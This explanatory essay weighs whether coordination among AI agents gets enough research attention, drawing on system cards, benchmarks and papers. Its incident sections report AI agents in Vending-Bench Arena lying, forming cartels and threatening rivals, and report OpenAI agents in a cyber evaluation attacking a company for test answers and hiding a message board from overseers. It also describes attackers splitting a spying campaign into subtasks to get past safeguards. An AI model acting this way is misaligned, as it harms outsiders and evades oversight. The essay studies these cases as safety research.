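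According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised for experts in multi-agent systems within the previous year, and OpenAI had a team for the subject. Most products still relied on roles that people wrote into the instructions. Epoch AI expected developers to replace these roles with training, and thought major announcements were likely within a year or two. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which has a trained orchestrator, about six months later.

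Large demonstrations came at the same time. The newsletter *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* describes two from January and February 2026. The software company Cursor ran 2,000 agents for a week to build a web browser, and Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler that could build a working Linux system. By September, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

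### What can be counted

Research attention could mean papers, tests, money, staff or computing power. For most of these, there is no public statistic comparing coordination with the rest of AI research.

| What to count | Best available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | A specialised conference in its 25th edition | The share of AI papers that deal with coordination |
| Capability tests at a model's launch | 2 of 38 for Claude Opus 5 | The same count for other developers' models |
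| Safety tests at a model's launch | None named in the contents list for Claude Opus 5 | The same count for other developers' models |
| Funding | $15 million to start one foundation in 2021 | Yearly spending on coordination and on AI research as a whole |
| Staff | Job advertisements at three leading developers by August 2025 | The number of people hired, and the total research staff |
| Computing power | About four times as much each year for the largest training runs | The share used to train agents together |

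Only the launch tests come with a total to compare them with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) provides the figure for computing power, which is an estimate of average growth over the last decade. Such growth can change the comparison quickly. If training agents together took up 1% of a developer's computing power, and the total grew fourfold in a year, that training would need 40 times as much computing power to reach 10% of the new total.

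The number of benchmarks has grown. *DecisionBench*, *SwarmBench*, *CooperBench*, *MasDrift*, *DelegationBench* and MAMUBench all appeared in 2026, and each tests some part of delegation or teamwork. That is a lot for a neglected subject, but it is weak evidence of how developers spend their money, because a hundred academic papers on small models can cost less than one large training run.

Some work would be hard to classify even with complete accounts. The training examples for SearchSwarm taught a model to delegate but also made it better at research when it worked alone, so the same training run could count as research on coordination or on single-model ability.

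### Tests at model launches

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model's abilities and safety. These cards are a useful measure of research attention because they show what developers thought worth checking before release.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, concludes that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. The two exceptions he names are the system card for Claude Opus 5, which has some basic tests of multi-agent capability, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses.

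The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists 38 tests, counting each lowest-level heading as one. Two of them, versions of the web research benchmark BrowseComp and the programming benchmark ProgramBench, use several agents. They make up 5% of the tests, but the part on multi-agent work fills six of the chapter's 43 pages, or 14%. The card's summary describes this work as orchestration. Neither heading suggests a test of equal partners or of agents that serve different people. The list does not include *CooperBench*, which its developers had already run on GPT-5.5 in May.

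The exceptions go back further than Anderson suggests, since at least two developers tested teams of agents before Opus 5. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% on BrowseComp with several agents and 83.7% alone, and Moonshot AI published swarm scores when it released Kimi K2.5. Both mainly measured how much better an orchestrator with helpers performs than a single agent.

Anderson's finding holds up better for safety. The Opus 5 card has long chapters on catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, misuse and alignment, but none of their headings refers to interaction between agents. Some tests under broader headings may still have involved more than one agent. Anthropic's experiments on lying scouts, price fixing and sabotage measure how agents interact, but they appeared in a separate research article three weeks later.

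Anderson describes how Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A launch test with one agent and a cooperative user would probably have missed the problem, because it would have given Claude no rivals to threaten and no partners for a cartel.

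### Capable teams and safe interactions

Research on coordination aims to make teams more capable, so that they finish more work or solve harder problems, and to make interactions safe, so that agents do not exceed their authority, spread bad behaviour or harm outsiders. These aims can conflict. In *MasDrift*, the deepest hierarchies finished the most tasks but also overstepped their authority most often, so ranking arrangements by completed tasks would put the least safe one first.

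Developers have a commercial reason to make teams of agents capable. Epoch AI points to programming, the most common use of language models, which it values at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A company can sell a team that finishes a program overnight, but it profits less directly from making sure its agents treat another company's customers fairly.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) want researchers to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives between agents as in the behaviour of individual models. They still consider safe individual models essential. They compare agents to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If nothing changes, more boats will ignore the next warning. Similarly, an agent that refuses to fix prices could lose business to agents that agree to.

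Recent incidents support their concern. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were trying to get the answers to their own test. According to Anderson, they set up a hidden message board using file names in an internal system, shared ways of breaking in, and justified continuing because other agents were doing it. OpenAI cleared the first board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually created another.

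The case is an imperfect guide to ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring and used models less likely to refuse cyberattacks. The agents also probably had to be looking for ways to cheat already to find the board, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour that had already begun. Still, a test of one agent could not have shown how the exploits and excuses would spread between agents.

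People can also use a team of agents to hide a harmful purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had made Claude split a spying campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's safeguards did not recognise that the subtasks formed an attack. Checking agents one at a time misses this kind of attack because the harmful purpose is only apparent when the subtasks are viewed together.

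When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe caused by misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty created by recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Research to make teams of agents more capable can make these problems worse. OpenAI trains models to act as subagents for an orchestrator, and Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training is an important reason its agents defer to each other. Deference is useful when a subagent receives a sensible brief but dangerous when an agent reads a peer's message proposing an attack. Training agents to resist others also has drawbacks, as the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena show.

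The evidence that coordination between agents is neglected is much stronger for safety than for capability. Developers already sell orchestrators, train them and report their scores. Safety researchers, including some at Anthropic, have begun to study how agents interact, but developers have not yet made testing these interactions a standard part of releasing a model.

### The case for social intelligence

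Jennings predicts that the next breakthrough will come from understanding societies of agents rather than from making individual agents smarter. He argues that hardly any interesting problem involves one agent working alone. A purchasing agent must deal with suppliers and banks, and a healthcare assistant with clinicians, patients and insurers. These parties have different information and aims, and each wants to keep control of its own decisions, so a central system cannot simply decide for all of them.

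This argument is most convincing for agents with different principals. Even a very intelligent agent for the heating company cannot decide what a publisher will accept for its sales figures. But the argument only shows that agents will need to coordinate. They may still learn to do so as they become more intelligent, just as they learned to write code and use tools.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on knowledge without having to rediscover it, while writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy those accounts supported. Evans and colleagues therefore call for as much effort on institutions for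 agents as on the agents themselves. By institutions they mean lasting roles and rules, like those of a court, where the position of judge matters more than who fills it.

The analogy is weaker because developers can improve individual models every few months, whereas people could not redesign their brains, and better organisation was one of the few ways they could become more capable. Genewein and colleagues make this point about AI that improves itself, and expect that changes to its own design could matter more than genetic changes have for humans since our species appeared.

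Evans and colleagues also cite their research on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. While solving problems, both models wrote out something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. Nobody had trained the models to debate, and in related experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made such debates more common.

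They read this as evidence that intelligence is social. It can equally support the opposing view, since training one model on its own answers was enough to produce a form of internal discussion. But that discussion takes place in one context, so no participant has to write a brief, guess what a stranger knows, or protect a different user's interests, which are the tasks that agent teams find hard.

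Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, take a more cautious position. They discuss how AI could advance from human level to superintelligence, which they describe as cognitive ability greater than that of large human organisations. Large collectives of agents are one of four possible paths they consider, along with scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and AI that improves its own development. Several could happen at once.

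Genewein and colleagues expect collectives to gain from working in parallel and from specialisation. A heating engineer spends years learning things that an accountant never learns, but in today's agent teams the "engineer" and the "accountant" are often the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues call this specialisation superficial and attribute the gains of current teams mostly to parallel work. They leave open whether a group of similar models can become more intelligent than its members, which Naam doubts.

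### The case for stronger models

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, writes that he was wrong to expect that people would have to organise agents as carefully as they build a company. He now thinks organising work is one more thing AI can learn. He calls this the Bitter Lesson applied to the organisation chart. The Bitter Lesson is the observation that general learning methods with more computing power tend to overtake rules that people design by hand.

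His main example is the Navier–Stokes swarm, in which OpenAI set the goals and Codex passed the best ideas between groups, but the agents did most of the coordinating themselves. In a smaller test he describes, he asked Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to find a topic for his newsletter, and it started three agents. It started thirteen when he described teams of brainstormers, researchers and readers in a few sentences.

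The newsletter example shows that a model will start and divide up a team with little help, although Codex had a mode switched on that tells the model it may delegate. The example does not show that thirteen agents found a better topic than one would have. Other swarms have needed more guidance. Cursor found that two planning agents sometimes built the same concept differently in separate parts of a program, so it changed their instructions so that no two branches of the work would decide the same question. When planners kept overwriting each other's files, Cursor had them record their decisions in shared design documents.

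The Bitter Lesson also does not settle how much effort coordination deserves. It is a reason to prefer learned organisation to organisation that people design, but a model still has to learn from something. Epoch AI, which made a similar prediction a year before Mollick, expected developers to spend computing power on training copies of a model to interact. That training would be research on coordination. Mollick's examples would support not working on coordination only if the models had learned it without such training, but OpenAI trains its models to work as subagents.

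### What successive models show

If coordination followed from individual intelligence, stronger models would do better on the same group tasks, and they do on most of the tasks that researchers have repeated.

| Task | Older or weaker models | Newer or stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes when one scout lies often | About 62% right (Sonnet models) | About 85% right (Mythos 5) |
| Using a fact that only one member knows | 17% to 36% right | About 85% right (Mythos 5) |
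| Settling a conflict between incompatible instructions | Mostly by force, or not at all | 98% truces (Mythos 5) |
| Building a game together | Many abandoned changes | Most changes merged, but little shared work except with Sonnet 5 |
| Programming in pairs | 20 points below one agent (GPT-5) | 5 points below one agent (GPT-5.5) |

Stronger models have tended to coordinate better in these results, which limits what one can conclude from Anthropic's statement that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Anthropic itself reports that more intelligent models are better at using facts known to only one member of a group. Its statement fits the exceptions better. Sonnet 5 shared work on the game better than the more capable Mythos Preview, and Mythos models often used unacceptable means, locking out the other agents before agreeing to a truce.

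A pair's score can also rise just because each agent has become a better programmer. On *CooperBench*, GPT-5 succeeded 48% of the time alone and 28% as a pair, so the pair kept 58% of the single agent's success. GPT-5.5 succeeded 56% of the time alone. If its pairs had kept the same proportion, they would have reached

0.58 × 56% ≈ 33%

The pairs actually reached 51%. By this estimate, better individual programming accounts for about 5 of the 23 points they gained. The other 18 came from better teamwork, or from the new harness that let agents fetch each other's code.

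Whether a stronger model loses more by working as a team also depends on the measure. In the computing budget scenarios of *Worse Together*, a team of Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 12% for a team of the weaker Sonnet 5. The Opus 5 team lost more in absolute terms, finishing 34 points behind its own coordinator, while the Sonnet 5 team finished 20 points behind. But the Opus 5 team lost less in relative terms, keeping 47% of its coordinator's result compared with 38% for the Sonnet 5 team.

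Smarter agents may do worse together in some situations. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that compete for a limited resource without central coordination. Sophisticated agents did worse than simple ones when the resource was scarce and better when it was plentiful. The crossover point depended on the capacity per agent.

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of general intelligence from those of training for teamwork. Newer models differ from older ones in both, and developers publish little about their teamwork training. The better scores show that developers' overall approach is improving coordination, but not that work on single models is responsible.

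Progress in single models can also make a team unnecessary. Kimi K3 alone scored higher on BrowseComp than the previous model's swarm. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of a study of 260 team configurations. It tests the study's rule that a team rarely helps once a single agent succeeds often enough. On two programming benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the configurations used to check it.

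However, the threshold depends on the task. As models improve, people give them harder work, and a single agent fails at it often enough that a team helps again.

### "Neglected" and "worth more effort"

A subject is neglected if it receives little attention compared with something else. It is worth more effort if the next researcher or dollar would achieve more there than elsewhere. A neglected subject may not meet that second test, perhaps because nobody knows how to make progress on it or because other work will solve its problems anyway. More people may also be needed in a crowded field if its problems are urgent enough.

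Suppose a developer has 980 researchers improving single models and 20 studying coordination, and that each doubling of a group brings the same benefit as the last. One more person makes the coordination group 5% larger but the other group only about 0.1% larger. The new researcher is therefore more useful in coordination if doubling that group is worth more than a 49th of what doubling the other would be worth:

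980 / 20 = 49

The coordination group has a large advantage here because it is small. But if stronger models would fix most coordination failures within a year without the group's help, the value of doubling it could fall below even that low threshold. The numbers are invented, and no developer has published the real ones. They show that Jennings and Mollick disagree mostly about the value of the work, which cannot be determined by counting researchers.

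Some kinds of coordination research deserve more attention than others. Elaborate hand-designed team structures already get plenty, and their value may not last, since Anthropic now advises companies to merge many of their subagents. Research on conflicts between users is more likely to stay useful, because those conflicts remain however capable the agents become. Adding interaction tests to system cards would take comparatively little work, because researchers have already built the benchmarks and a developer would mainly have to run them before each release and publish the results.
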